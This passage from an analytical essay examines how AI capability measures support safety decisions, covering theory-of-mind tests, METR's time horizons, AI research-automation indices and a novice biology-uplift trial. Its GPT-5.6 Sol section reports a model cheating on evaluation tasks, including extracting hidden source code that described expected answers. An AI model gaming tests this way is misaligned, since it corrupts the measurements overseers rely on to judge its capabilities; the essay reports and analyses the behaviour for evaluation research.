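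3. **Controls.** Ask where the object is and whether the character could see it. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses true-belief tasks as a baseline to separate poor comprehension from a lack of theory of mind. Give people the same stories and questions.
4. **Predictions in both directions.** Ask where the character will look. In other stories, describe where the character looked and ask what the character probably knew.
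5. **Action.** Let the system send the character one message or none. It should reveal the new location only to a character who wants the object and doesn't know where it is. Award credit only if the system acts correctly in all four combinations of wanting and knowing, because a system that never sends a message would be right in three of them.
6. **Internal check.** Find a representation inside the model that tracks the character's belief, and alter it. The predicted search and the message should change, but the answer about the object's real location should not.

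Suppose each condition has 400 stories, and one person and the model each answer every story once. If accuracy is near 90 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them is about 4 percentage points. The two sides could therefore agree to treat a model as matching people if, in every condition, the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 10 points of zero.

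| Result | Attribution by matching answers | Attribution by computation |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches people in every condition, including true beliefs | Supported | Necessary, but not enough |
| It fails when what the character could see or hear changes, though it answers the control questions correctly and people succeed | Refuted | Refuted for a general procedure |
| It fails the control questions too | Undecided | Undecided |
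| It predicts the search correctly but sends the wrong messages | Supported for prediction, refuted for action | Weakened, since the belief does not guide action |
| Its answers in the two directions contradict each other, while people's do not | Refuted for that part of the test | Refuted for the Bayesian account |
| Altering the internal representation changes only the search and the message | No further evidence needed | Supported |
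| Altering it changes nothing | No effect on the verdict | Undecided, since the researcher may have found the wrong representation |

If a model matches people in every condition but nobody can find the representation it uses, the first side will attribute theory of mind to it, while the second will still withhold judgement until someone finds out how the model produces its answers.

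## Three measures used in safety decisions

Psychologists can leave open for years whether a language model has theory of mind, but a company about to release a model must soon decide whether it could automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon. Three kinds of measure now inform such decisions, and each depends on a theory that links the test results to what people want to know.

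| Measure | Construct | Theory that links the test to it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Ability to complete well-specified software work | Tasks that take skilled people longer are also harder for AI systems |
| Measures of AI research automation | AI's share in AI research, or how much it speeds that research up | Work records or benchmark scores reflect AI's contribution |
| Biological uplift | How much an AI system helps a person do dangerous laboratory work | What the system knows becomes help that the person can use |

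### Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR measures an AI system's capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a system completes half the time. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

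METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. Each agent then attempts each task six times.

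METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as in the multiplication test, with human time in place of the number of digits. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of the time, so every doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted separately for each agent. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(a/b). Suppose an agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks and halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and even at four hours, so the agent's 50 per cent horizon is four hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is one hour, because odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 per cent chance of success.

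According to METR, the hours in a four-hour horizon describe the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes people. Many people misread the figure as the time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

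The theory behind the scale treats the time a task takes a human as one of the task's demands. METR restricts it to tasks that are hard to split up. By its definition, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The theory predicts that success falls steadily as tasks get longer, and that tasks of the same length are about equally hard.

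The second prediction is only roughly correct. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Some feature of the tasks other than their length must therefore strongly affect whether GPT-5 succeeds. The horizon describes its average success on METR's mixture of tasks, but does not predict which two-hour tasks it will complete.

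Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the first prediction with the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He dropped the straight-line assumption and let the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The resulting curve is mostly close to straight but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for these systems than a 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress across models would seem to speed up over the flat stretch and slow down afterwards. Fithian's estimate also predicted held-out results better than METR's. He recommends publishing a diagnostic plot with each horizon so that readers can see where the scale works.

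The scale also has an upper limit. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That is still a small number, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50 per cent point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

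### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | What the number describes |
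|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules by a model that was able to break them |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the attempts where it did not cheat |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting a pass by any route |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At seven months per doubling, that difference would be more than two and a half years of progress. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

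More data of the same kind would not settle which figure is right, because the two figures measure different things. A customer who wants working software has reason to count a rigged submission as a failure. Someone who wants to know what GPT-5.6 Sol could do honestly learns little from an attempt in which it cheated. On the dispositional account of capability, those attempts are closer to missing data than to failures. But leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone like the attempts METR kept. The 71-hour figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and the 11.3-hour figure is too low if it cheats because cheating is quicker. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

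The figure of over 270 hours has the weakest justification. METR's human times measure how long people take to solve a task properly, and there is no reason to expect finding a hidden answer to get harder at the same rate. A week-long task with an exposed answer may be easier to cheat on than a ten-minute task without one. When cheating counts as success, the theory that gives the hours their meaning no longer applies. The cheating is still important evidence about how the model behaves, but it would be better reported as a separate rate.

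An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. METR believes that the scaffold's instructions and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could close the known loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. They would still have to choose a definition, but they would no longer have to guess how honest attempts would have gone.

METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support, because the question was whether this model had departed from it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal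 teams had to approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has since revised its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the new tasks. Some would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

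These results fit a limit that METR had already acknowledged. Its original tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and its agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations of the horizon greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

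Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating the horizon as a forecast of research work, but weaker evidence that METR measured badly what it set out to measure, because the tasks differ. Within its range, the horizon supports comparisons between systems on self-contained software tasks. METR has found similar rates of improvement in other fields, but at different absolute levels, so an eight-hour horizon in software does not imply an eight-hour horizon in law or biology.

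### How much of AI research does AI do?

Measures of research automation matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems have not reached this point and may never do so, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Benchmark scores alone cannot track how close it is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have actually automated, or whether people can still oversee it.

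In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic found Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

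The index measures the division of labour, meaning who does the work and how closely people supervise it. It does not measure how much faster the work gets done. A simple calculation shows how much the division of labour and the speed-up can differ. It assumes that the shares of work are also shares of time, that people do one task after another, and that exactly 26 per cent of the work is at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent lower.

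| Assumption about the time saved | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising Claude takes as long as doing the work | 100% | None |
| Work that Claude leads takes no time and nothing else changes | 74% | 1.35 times |
| Work that Claude leads takes no time and shared work takes half as long | 10% + 32% = 42% | 2.4 times |

The same index value is compatible with all three. In practice, the relation is less simple because tasks overlap and limited computing power also delays research.

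Anthropic reports the speed-up separately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August Risk Report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate in the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model) as at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's speed-up estimates were therefore still compatible with less than a doubling when it reported that Claude led a quarter of the work.

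METR then examined the question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judged that the true figure was in the wider range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR attributed the difference to its own use of data from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

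These figures do not directly contradict Anthropic's August statement, because the comparisons differ. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI. METR compared progress on an index of benchmark scores with progress in an earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives 2.4, so METR's result does not rule out that AI alone doubled the pace.

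The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks from her reading of the report that the company has already crossed it. METR warns that the index behind that judgement covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. It adds that the figure could underestimate later progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

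In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This construct describes what a system can do, whereas Anthropic's index describes how a company divides its work, and a company could have such a system but rarely use it.

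The definition doesn't state a success rate or how much direction is allowed. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with the definition, which requires human direction, but an intern would qualify whether it needed one correction or twenty. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, left out cases with uncertain outcomes, and estimated how long each task would take a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

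OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure counts the hours that agents run. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten agents that try the same failing idea for a workday would add ten agent-workdays and no progress. OpenAI expects research to advance more slowly than such numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. High-level planning still makes up very little of what its agents produce.

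### Laboratories that measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to count, and they hold the records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built its index from internal material such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. If the AI rater consistently overrated AI's contribution, the index would be too high. People could check for this by reading a sample of the records without seeing the AI's ratings.

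Asking staff is no substitute for measurement. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size of a staff survey and the framing of its questions, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. In METR's own survey, listed in its *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gives reasons to be sceptical of that figure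 too.

Giving outside evaluators access helps only partly. For the November study, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, but removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

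There is good evidence that agents do much more research work than they did at the start of 2026, because different kinds of records at two competing companies show the increase. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously, and OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue. None of the measures shows that recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense of a system that builds its successor alone, has begun.

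### From biological knowledge to laboratory work

For biological weapons, the central worry is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A test of the system alone cannot measure this. Leading language models have outperformed experts on questions about biological knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. Inferring uplift from these results requires assuming that a lack of such knowledge stops novices, that they can get it from the model and recognise wrong answers, and that it helps with hands-on work.

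Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested these assumptions together in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Without guidance from staff, all participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model, and the researchers had chosen the main outcome before the trial began.

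That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that the models helped people finish, but the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the group with language models would have had the higher rate.

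The interval is so wide because very few people finished. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an effect that a government would care about.

Partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to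 2.62). This analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome, but it was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned result of the same size.

Hong and colleagues think that knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect details in one task. The people who used them most did no better at cell culture. People with and without access to models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access became less confident that the models helped, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

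Alternatively, the participants may not have drawn out what the models could do. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have gained more. The trial cannot distinguish this explanation from a lack of useful knowledge in the models. The difference matters for safety because better training or a better interface could let users draw out more without any change in the model.

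The result applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, which included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Newer models may make fewer errors, work with specialised tools or guide a user step by step, and people are getting used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

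Higher knowledge scores also do not establish that newer models give large uplift. Hong and colleagues gave the whole group all the models at once, so they could not test whether a model with a higher score helps more. A larger trial could randomly assign novices to an older model, a newer one or the internet alone, and use tasks easy enough for more people to finish. If the newer model's advantage on knowledge tests led to more success in the laboratory, evaluators would have some basis for estimating the next model's uplift before anyone could run another trial.
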